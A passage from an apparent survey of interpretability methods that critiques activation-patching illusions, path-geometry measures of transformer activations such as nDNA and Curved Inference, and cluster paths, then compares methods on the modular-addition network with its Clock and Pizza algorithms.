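Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. A direction in one feed-forward layer seemed to control which name the model chose, but most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. A direction tied to the subject-inhibition heads, which earlier work had identified, kept more of its effect. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction that changes the output most. Engels and Gurnee and their colleagues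 derived their shapes from the activations, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They show that the definition also covers explanations most people would accept, including some that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides agree that a patch can work through a dormant route, but they disagree about when that makes an explanation wrong.

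Checking whether the network could produce the patched activation is not enough to identify a misleading patch. In the example, the misleading patch gives (1, −1, 0), and patching the first number, which the network does use, gives (−1, 0, 1). Neither activation occurs naturally. Testing the parts of a direction separately distinguishes the two patches here, because patching the first number alone changes the output, while patching either part of the misleading direction alone does not.

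## Length and curvature of an input's path through the layers

Instead of measuring one layer at a time, some researchers follow one input through all the layers and treat its activations h₀, h₁, …, h_L as points on a path. They usually measure:

- **Length**, the sum of the distances between successive points.
- **Turning angle**, the angle between one step and the next. It is 0° if the direction stays the same and 180° if it reverses.
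- **Length-to-chord ratio**, the length divided by the straight-line distance from the first point to the last. It is 1 for a straight path.

In a transformer, each step of the path is the update that a layer adds to the residual stream. If a token moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the path's length is 2, its turning angle is 90°, and the ratio of its length to the straight-line distance between its endpoints is 2/√2, or 1.41. Researchers compute these numbers in the full space too, but it isn't obvious what a long or crooked path implies about the computation.

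### Paths over layers and paths over tokens

The activations for a text form a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. A path over layers runs down one column and shows how the network revises that token's vector. A path over tokens runs along one row and shows how that layer's vectors change from token to token.

Hosseini and Fedorenko reported in 2023 that language models learn to straighten paths over tokens. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) replicates this in Gemma-2-27B with 600 passages. The paths became straighter through the early layers, were straightest at layers 15 to 25, and then became more curved. They straightened less for random text. The paper treats straightening as a sign of prediction, which makes sense because a straight path is easier to extend to the next point.

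An average angle of 90° between successive steps is straighter than chance for a path over tokens, but not for a path through the layers. A layer path made of independent random updates turns by about 90° at each step. If successive tokens have unrelated activations x₁, x₂ and x₃ of equal length, the path over tokens turns by about 120°, because x₂ ends one step and begins the next, which makes (x₂ − x₁)·(x₃ − x₂) about −‖x₂‖².

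The number of points in a path also affects its measured geometry. The directness of a random walk (the inverse of its length-to-chord ratio) falls from about 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.03 after 1,000. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured paths over the tokens that models generate while solving problems. Correcting for output length reversed the sign of the relationship between problem difficulty and path geometry in all three subject areas.

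Even a meaningful path over tokens may play no part in the model's computation. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that people need more effort to read words that turn the activation away from its recent direction. But at the layer where the model makes its prediction, the direction hardly persisted from one token to the next, and the paper concludes that the model doesn't use the trajectory for its own processing.

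### The neural DNA project

In *Neural Genomics of AI Foundation Models*, Das (2025) makes the most ambitious case for measuring an input's path through the layers. Das calls the measurements neural DNA, or nDNA, and presents them as a stable "fingerprint" that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. They are meant to show how fine-tuning, compression or merging changes a model.

The nDNA website argues that weights and attention maps are poor guides to behaviour because they can change while behaviour does not. For example, reordering the neurons in a feed-forward block, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, leaves the network's function unchanged. For attention maps, the evidence is the alternative weights and removable heads discussed earlier. The website concludes that one should study the path an input takes through the layers instead.

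These premises are sound, but paths can also change while behaviour stays the same. Multiplying a transformer's starting vectors and every block's output by ten makes every path ten times as long, but the normalisation steps undo the scaling, so the model gives the same answers. In a network without normalisation, layer 3 could add a vector that no other block reads and layer 4 could subtract it, which would lengthen and bend the path without affecting the output.

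### Three quantities with several definitions

The nDNA project measures spectral curvature (how sharply the path bends), thermodynamic length (how much work the model does) and a belief vector field (which way the model is being pushed). The main page of its website defines the nDNA score as a weighted sum over layers, where each layer's term is the product of its curvature, thermodynamic length and belief vector length. The formulas on that page differ from those in nDNA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

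| Quantity | Main page | FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral curvature | ‖hₗ₊₁ − 2hₗ + hₗ₋₁‖, the size of the second difference | Eigenvalues of a graph that links similar tokens within one layer |
| Thermodynamic length | Squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights, summed over a data set | Sum of the distances between successive layers |
| Belief vector | Gradient of the output's log-probability with respect to the activation, averaged over inputs from one culture or setting | Gradient of the log-probability that a classifier gives to a concept |

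The second difference counts changes in step length as curvature, as well as bending. The points 0, 1 and 3 lie on a straight line, but their second difference is 3 − 2 × 1 + 0 = 1 because the steps between them have lengths 1 and 2.

The graph version doesn't use the path. If the tokens at a layer fall into two unconnected groups, the graph's second-smallest eigenvalue is zero whether their paths are straight or crooked. The FAQ also uses two formulas of this kind. One divides the second-smallest eigenvalue by the largest, and the other averages several of the smallest eigenvalues.

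The two lengths can differ completely. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, and so is the main page's thermodynamic length, however far the activations have moved. Using every text twice also doubles this length. The main page gives another formula, an integral based on Fisher information, which measures a step by how much it changes the output probabilities. Multiplying the activations by ten would not affect it, so it comes closest to the promised fingerprint, but it isn't interchangeable with the other two.

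Averaging can hide strong effects in the belief vector. If one input has the gradient (1, 0) and another (−1, 0), the average is zero. The FAQ's version avoids this problem but requires a classifier for the concept.

The main page has a table, labeled illustrative, of all three quantities for layers 20 to 30. For layer 23, the table lists the belief vector's length as 0.6912 and one of the vector's entries as 1.0042. A vector can't be shorter than one of its entries, so these numbers can't be measurements of the quantities as defined.

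### Curved Inference

*Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) uses one consistent definition of curvature and tests whether emotional, moral or other charged wording bends an input's path through the layers of Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b. It uses 20 sets of prompts, each with a neutral version and four variants (moderately positive, strongly positive, moderately negative and strongly negative). In one set, the neutral prompt includes an instruction to practise a presentation "repeatedly", and the variants replace this word with "eagerly", "passionately", "nervously" or "desperately".

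An earlier version of the analysis measured bending on a UMAP projection. When Manson compared angles in the projection with angles in the full space, the median correlation was 0.47 for Gemma and −0.25 for LLaMA. Both were below the 0.80 minimum set for the analysis, so Manson dropped the projection. The poor match is unsurprising because UMAP is designed to preserve neighbours, not angles.

The replacement works in the full space but weights directions by their effect on the output. If U is the final matrix, which turns a vector into vocabulary scores, the length of a step v is ‖Uv‖, the size of the change in the scores if one applied U immediately. This ties the measure to the model's vocabulary, but it can give too little weight to a direction that a middle layer uses and the final matrix hardly uses.

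Manson estimates the path's velocity v and acceleration a from three neighbouring layers and computes

κ = √(‖v‖²‖a‖² − (v·a)²) / ‖v‖³

For the points 0, 1 and 3, v and a lie along the same line, so κ is zero, as it should be. The table compares this formula with the other measures, using ordinary distances and a step of one per layer.

| Measure | Points 0, 1, 3 on a line | Points (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | If all activations are ten times as large |
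|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | 2 | Ten times as large |
| Turning angle | 0° | 90° | Unchanged |
| Length-to-chord ratio | 1 | 1.41 | Unchanged |
| Second difference | 1 | 1.41 | Ten times as large |
| Curvature κ | 0 | 2.83 | One tenth as large |

The last column matters for comparisons between models. Curvature has units of one over length, like the reciprocal of a circle's radius, so a model with larger activations has lower curvature even if its paths have the same shape. In neutral prompts, mean curvature was 0.0743 for LLaMA and about 0.00004 for Gemma. Manson interprets this as strong bending in LLaMA and weak, shallow bending in Gemma. But charged wording changed Gemma's step size 400 to 600 times as much as LLaMA's, which suggests that the two models' activations have very different scales. Turning angles would have allowed a fairer comparison.

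The same problem affects Manson's finding that paths with larger steps have lower curvature, with correlations of −0.56 in Gemma and −0.89 in LLaMA. Manson suggests that LLaMA may have a limited budget to divide between moving and turning, but the formula alone can produce a strong negative correlation. For example, three paths of identical shape with sizes of 1, 2 and 4 have curvatures in the proportions 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives a correlation of −0.93 between size and curvature.

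Charged wording had a small effect on average curvature. In LLaMA, the mean rose about 0.9 per cent, from 0.0743 for neutral prompts to 0.0750 for strongly negative ones. Manson also measured the absolute change at each token and layer, which averaged about a tenth of the mean curvature. Absolute changes can't cancel out, so this average would be above zero after almost any change of wording.

Manson then tested whether strong wording had a larger effect than moderate wording, using eight tests that covered two models, two measures, and positive and negative prompts. Two tests had p-values below 0.05, both for positive prompts in LLaMA, with 0.006 for curvature and 0.016 for step size. The other six ranged from 0.127 to 0.389. Multiplying the two lowest p-values by eight to correct for the number of tests gives 0.048 and 0.128, so only the curvature result stays just below 0.05.

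Heat maps showed almost no difference between neutral and charged prompts until the charged word appeared. Manson reads this as visual confirmation that the word bends the path. But in these models, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the representations have to be the same up to the first changed word.

Manson acknowledges that the study had no random-weight, scrambled or synonym baseline. A synonym baseline would be especially useful, because replacing "repeatedly" with "frequently" would show how much the path changes when the emotional tone stays the same. The study also didn't test the models' behaviour, so the results don't show that curvature affects what a model writes.

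### Random paths and untrained networks

Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, did include a null comparison. They recorded the paths of 100 words, one from each of 100 sentences, in 12 models. For each path, they generated 1,000 others with the same step lengths but random directions. For the four models shown in the table, the random paths had essentially no angles below 80° or above 100°.

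| Model | Angles measured | Below 80° | Above 100° | Length-to-chord ratio | Ratio for random paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 1,100 | 25 | 20 | 5.29 | 3.42 |
| DeBERTa, base | 1,100 | 21 | 236 | 2.71 | 2.63 |
| BERT, large | 2,300 | 527 | 106 | 10.07 | 4.72 |
| RoBERTa, large | 2,300 | 563 | 23 | 5.05 | 4.62 |

A random path with N equal steps has a ratio of about √N, which is 3.46 for 12 layers and 4.90 for 24, close to the values in the last column. A trained network would therefore have a high ratio even if its path looked random. In large BERT the ratio is more than twice the random value, even though many consecutive steps point in similar directions, so some later updates must undo earlier ones.

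The counts of angles are weaker evidence because Di Sipio and colleagues drew random directions from the whole space, while a network's updates may lie mostly in fewer dimensions, where random angles vary more. If base BERT's updates were random but confined to about 140 of its 768 dimensions, about 2 per cent of the angles would fall below 80° and 2 per cent above 100°. This roughly matches the table, but confinement would not explain the higher ratio.

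The paper compares the network to general relativity and treats bent paths as evidence that the space of activations is curved. Bent paths don't show this, because a path can bend in flat space. In a further test, Di Sipio and colleagues removed "river" from "They went to the river bank yesterday" and found that the path of "bank" changed more than when they removed "yesterday". But removing "river", unlike removing "yesterday", also moves "bank" to an earlier position. BERT adds a vector for each position, so part of the difference may come from position rather than meaning.

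*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) tested three small language models on 150 short prompts, with untrained networks as a baseline. It reports average turning angles of 41° to 48° for multi-step reasoning and 15° to 18° for simple changes of wording, such as "cat" and "a cat". In the untrained networks, which had random weights, the groups of prompts differed by less than 3°. If this result holds up, training produces the difference, but the difference may still reflect the prompts' length or vocabulary instead of the reasoning they require.

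Pandey and colleagues show that the distance between two meanings of an ambiguous word rises steadily through the layers, and that the steady rise disappears when they shuffle the layers. This control is less useful because shuffling would disrupt any steady rise, whatever caused it. The figure's caption also refers to "mock data", so the numbers need an independent replication. Pandey and colleagues say that all their findings are observational.

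### Interventions on direction and size

Researchers disagree about whether a path measure should include the size of the activations. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues against normalising them, because the size of an update indicates its importance to the computation. Interventions in ten models suggest that direction matters more. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) altered one part of the residual stream at a single early layer and measured the shift in the output probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A change that affected direction produced an average divergence of 2.8, about 60 times as much as a change in size alone. This result is consistent with the normalisation before each block and supports using turning angles rather than length or the second difference.

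That experiment did not test curvature. Curvature is hard to test because straightening a path requires changing a layer's update, which also carries information. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be the lost information rather than the missing bend. A better test would turn an update by the same angle in many different directions. If the angle itself mattered, these changes should have similar effects.

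### Cluster paths

A path can also be a list of categories. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) groups the activations at each chosen layer with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. An image's path is the list of clusters it falls into, such as 2 → 5 → 1 across three layers. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten doesn't change the clusters. But k-means uses ordinary distances, so it can miss a feature that has little variance and a large effect on the output, as PCA can.

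They first tried the method on a network with a known shortcut, which they created by putting a red patch on cats and a blue patch on dogs in 90 per cent of the training images. The network classified 96.5 per cent of similar test images correctly but only 54 per cent when the patch colours were random, so it had learned to use the colours. The two main cluster paths were consistent with this. One contained 4,578 images, and 4,576 of them had blue patches. It included 52 cats, so at least 50 cats with blue patches followed the same path as the dogs.

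For a network that sorts faces into five hair types, faithfulness was measured by training a separate classifier to predict the network's output from the cluster path.

| Information given to the classifier | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| Full path, 5 clusters in the final layer | 81% |
| Full path, 10 clusters in the final layer | 88% |
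| Full path, 15 clusters in the final layer | About 90% |

Adding the earlier layers to the final layer's coarse clusters raises the faithfulness score by 10 percentage points. The later gains come from dividing the final layer into more clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler don't give a score for 15 final clusters alone, so the earlier layers may add much less at that point. This kind of faithfulness shows only that a path predicts the answer, and they describe their paths as statistical correlation, not causal evidence.

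The paths can be more sensitive to changes in the input than the network's answers are. Shifting the face images by up to 5 per cent and rescaling them by up to 10 per cent left 92 per cent of the answers unchanged, but only 78 per cent of the cluster assignments. The researchers suggest using changes in cluster assignment as an early warning that a network is becoming unreliable. But an activation near the border between two clusters can switch after a tiny movement, so the warning would require checking how far the activations had moved.

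## One small network seen through every method

Researchers understand one small transformer in unusual detail. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime. They worked out its algorithm from the weights, so we can use the network to check what each picture and measurement reveals.

### The task and the algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on inputs of the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. The correct output is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so the answer for 100 and 20 is 7. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons in its feed-forward block. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it began to answer new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through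 the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

The algorithm, now known as Clock, has three steps.

1. The lookup table places each number on a circle. The number a has the angle A = 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the circle's frequency.
2. The attention and feed-forward blocks combine the coordinates of a and b to get those of their sum, using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
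3. Each possible answer c, with angle C, gets the score cos(A + B − C), which is highest for the right answer.

On a clock with twelve hours, 4 and 9 have angles of 120° and 270° and coordinates (−0.5, 0.87) and (0, −1). The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, the coordinates of the point at 30°, or one o'clock. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

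With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer itself. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.990 on the second. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, used three or four circles with mostly different frequencies.

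### Circles in the number vectors

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied PCA to the number vectors of similar networks that add modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. In the two networks they examined most closely, the first and second components showed a circle, as did the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth. The numbers don't go round in counting order. On one circle, 0 and 1 are 17 places apart.

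Plotting the second component against the third would mix two circles and show neither. The components themselves can also mix the circles if both have the same radius, because all four components then have equal variance and PCA may return any axes in that four-dimensional space.

Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem with a Fourier transform, which measures each frequency separately, but a Fourier transform needs the numbers in the right order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows this for networks that multiply modulo a prime. These networks had seemed to use every frequency, but only a few remain when the numbers are listed as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵, which is 5. The network turns out to multiply in this way, by adding exponents.

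Circles are common in these networks but not universal. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones. Some of the rest had lines or more complicated curves. The test required the first four components to match single waves almost perfectly, so it may also have rejected networks whose circles PCA had mixed together. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circles a robust regularity and cites Zhong and colleagues among others.

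A visible circle may also contribute little to the network's answers. The number vectors in Nanda and colleagues' network contained a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly used. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks had three extra circles that gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy by themselves.

### What t-SNE would be expected to show

Judging by its formulas, t-SNE would do badly on these number vectors, though this is an expectation rather than a published result. If the vectors lie exactly on circles, the distance between any two depends only on the difference between their numbers. Every vector then has the same set of distances to the others, so the data have no clusters or outliers, and any clumps on the map would be false.

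If the five circles all have a radius of 1, each number's nearest neighbours are those 16 above and 16 below it, at a distance of 2.20. Numbers 22 away are at 2.29, and numbers 33 away are at 2.32. The next number in counting order is at 3.73, which is further than average. t-SNE would probably keep many of the closest pairs together and separate others, and none of the five circles would be recognisable. It should draw a ring if given only one circle and a good starting position, as it did for Kobak and Linderman.

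TwoNN, which estimates intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours, should also fail. Each number's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio of their distances is zero and the formula divides by zero.

### Attention over every pair

For one sum, only the "=" row of the attention map matters, and nearly all its weight falls on the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues' fitted formula for one head gives almost all the weight to 8 in both "0 8 =" and "8 0 =", but divides it almost equally between the numbers in "0 16 =". Someone who saw only the first two maps might conclude that the head picks out 8s.

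The pattern appears only over all 12,769 pairs. Each head's weight on a is then close to

0.5 + α(cos A − cos B) + β(sin A − sin B)

with the angles taken from one of the circles. This formula explains 98 to 99 per cent of the variation in each head's weights.

Two of the heads use these waves to multiply. The attention weight is a wave and the value vector contains waves, so their product supplies terms such as cos A cos B. The other two heads have equally striking maps but only amplify the number vectors. When one gives a weight of 0.8 to a, the other gives it about 0.2, and both copy nearly the same information from it, so together they add each number at full strength whatever the weights are. Nanda and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of head by examining their value and output matrices.

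### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on the five frequencies by writing its output scores for all pairs as a sum of waves and deleting some of the waves. They also removed parts of the network's activations. Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73.

| What they removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00000024 |
| Every output wave outside the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
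| The neurons' activity along ten directions, two for each frequency | 5.27 |
| The output of all the attention heads | 24.3 |

Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. This is strong evidence that the network's answers depend on these five frequencies and little else. It is weaker evidence of how the network computes the sum.

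### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues found networks that have the same circles but seem to add differently, using an algorithm they call Pizza. Attention in these networks is constant, so a and b always get equal weight.

1. Place a and b on a circle, as in Clock.
2. Take the midpoint between them.
3. Find the midpoint's angle and double it to get the angle of the sum.

The midpoint of 4 and 9 on the twelve-hour clock is (−0.25, −0.07), at an angle of 195°. Doubling the angle gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices. Clock has to multiply coordinates, but Pizza needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A feed-forward block can compute absolute values easily.

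The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos((A − B)/2)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 + 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 + 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre regardless of the correct answer. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but many pairs are nearly opposite, so the network needs other circles to handle them.

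Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart.

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a small change in each number's vector would affect an answer's score. Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the effects should match. The similarity was 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network.
- **Distance irrelevance** measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It was 0.17 for Pizza, where the score depends heavily on the difference, and 0.85 for Clock.
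- **Circle isolation** keeps only one circle in the number vectors. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero at certain differences, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. However, the first measure succeeds partly because of the architecture. A network with constant attention receives little besides the sum of the two vectors, so its gradients have to be nearly symmetric whatever it learns.

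Removing frequencies would not have revealed whether the network was a Clock or a Pizza. Nanda and colleagues' network improved when they kept only the part of the neurons' activity that varies with a + b, but a Pizza network should improve too, because its extra factor averages 0.64 and the change would turn its scores into smaller Clock scores. The fit to the output is more informative, since the Clock formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in Nanda and colleagues' scores but could explain at most about 81 per cent in pure Pizza scores.

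### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one general method, though they could still differ in detail. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a whole number below 15 leaves 2 after division by 3 and 3 after division by 5, it must be 8. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and a few frequencies together single out one.

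Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that networks with constant and ordinary attention use the same algorithm, with equivalent geometry. They start from the finding that the input to most first-layer neurons, before the nonlinear function, is close to

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are fixed for each neuron. They prove that if the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency form the Pizza disc, in two dimensions. If the shifts are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four. Clock's circle can't arise from such neurons.

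They then applied PCA to the neurons of two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of Clock and the other of Pizza. Both gave the same disc, with over 99 per cent of the variance in two components. A feed-forward network that receives the two number vectors side by side gave a torus. Across hundreds of trained networks, they also recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most, and measured how much the distributions of these pairs differed between designs. The difference between constant and ordinary attention was 0.03, while each differed from the side-by-side design by 0.17 to 0.20. Both kinds of attention also had similar numbers of holes in each layer's shape.

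This is good evidence that the two designs have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. It is weaker evidence that they share one algorithm, because the remaining 1 per cent of the variance may matter. The paper's appendix reports that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a wave in a + b, the product that Clock needs. The two designs differed by 0.78 in gradient symmetricity, although the measure didn't separate every pair of networks. The appendix also concludes that both attention designs are far from adding vectors, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that both form the vector-addition disc.

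McCracken and colleagues tested the simple neurons by replacing first-layer neurons with their fitted waves, which left accuracy intact across many training settings. But accuracy is an insensitive measure here, because the frequencies can correct one another's errors. A better test would remove only the extra wave in a + b from a network with ordinary attention and check whether the network's gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance move to Pizza's values.

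Part of the disagreement comes from describing the neurons at different points. Nanda and colleagues described them after the nonlinear function, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues described them before it. That function can turn a sum of waves into products, so both descriptions may be accurate. The disagreement doesn't seem settled, though *The Discrete-Log Clock* still describes the addition algorithm as fully worked out.

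The dispute shows that a shape alone doesn't identify the algorithm. A network can multiply or average points on the same circle, and the same disc can leave out a small product that affects the output. Researchers also have to find out which operation the network applies to the shape.

### Addition in language models

This network suits every method unusually well, for reasons that don't apply to a language model. It has one task, so a PCA plot doesn't mix in variance from others. Its training penalised large weights, which removed most of what it had memorised. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can plot an attention weight for every one. They also know from arithmetic which waves to look for.

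Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, nevertheless found something similar in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for ordinary sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The activations for the numbers lay close to a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, they patched in activations rebuilt from this helix and measured how far the right answer's score recovered. It recovered by 7.21 with the helix, 6.13 with the same number of principal components and 8.34 with the full activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this effect. PCA did better than the helix on three other tasks, including division by 5, so the helix doesn't capture everything the model uses.

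Kantamneni and Tegmark also argue that the models use Clock, mainly because a helix for a + b appears at the last token and patching it in restores much of the answer. This evidence supports a circular code for the sum, but it doesn't show that the models multiply coordinates, as Clock does, because Pizza also ends with a circular code. They cite earlier work that attributes arithmetic in language models to a collection of rules of thumb in separate neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports several neurons that track the last digit of a sum, but only one each for remainders after division by 2 and by 5. The circles that repeat every 2 and 5 may therefore be spread over many neurons.

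### The methods side by side

| Method | What it showed in the small network | What it left open | Test that decided the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA of the number vectors | Circles, in the networks that have them | Which circles the network uses, and how it adds | Keeping one circle at a time, then comparing gradients and scores |
| t-SNE of the number vectors (expected) | Some of the closest pairs | The circles and their frequencies | A Fourier transform of the full vectors |
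| Attention maps over all pairs | A wave of one frequency in each head | Whether a head multiplies or amplifies | Examining the value and output matrices |
| Removing frequencies | The answer depends on five frequencies | Clock or Pizza | The fit of each formula to the output scores |
| Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance | A clear difference between typical Clock and Pizza networks | Whether these are two algorithms or two ends of a range | Not settled |
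| PCA of the neurons' inputs | Nearly the same disc in both kinds of network | Whether the small remainder affects the output | Not settled; removing the remainder would test it |
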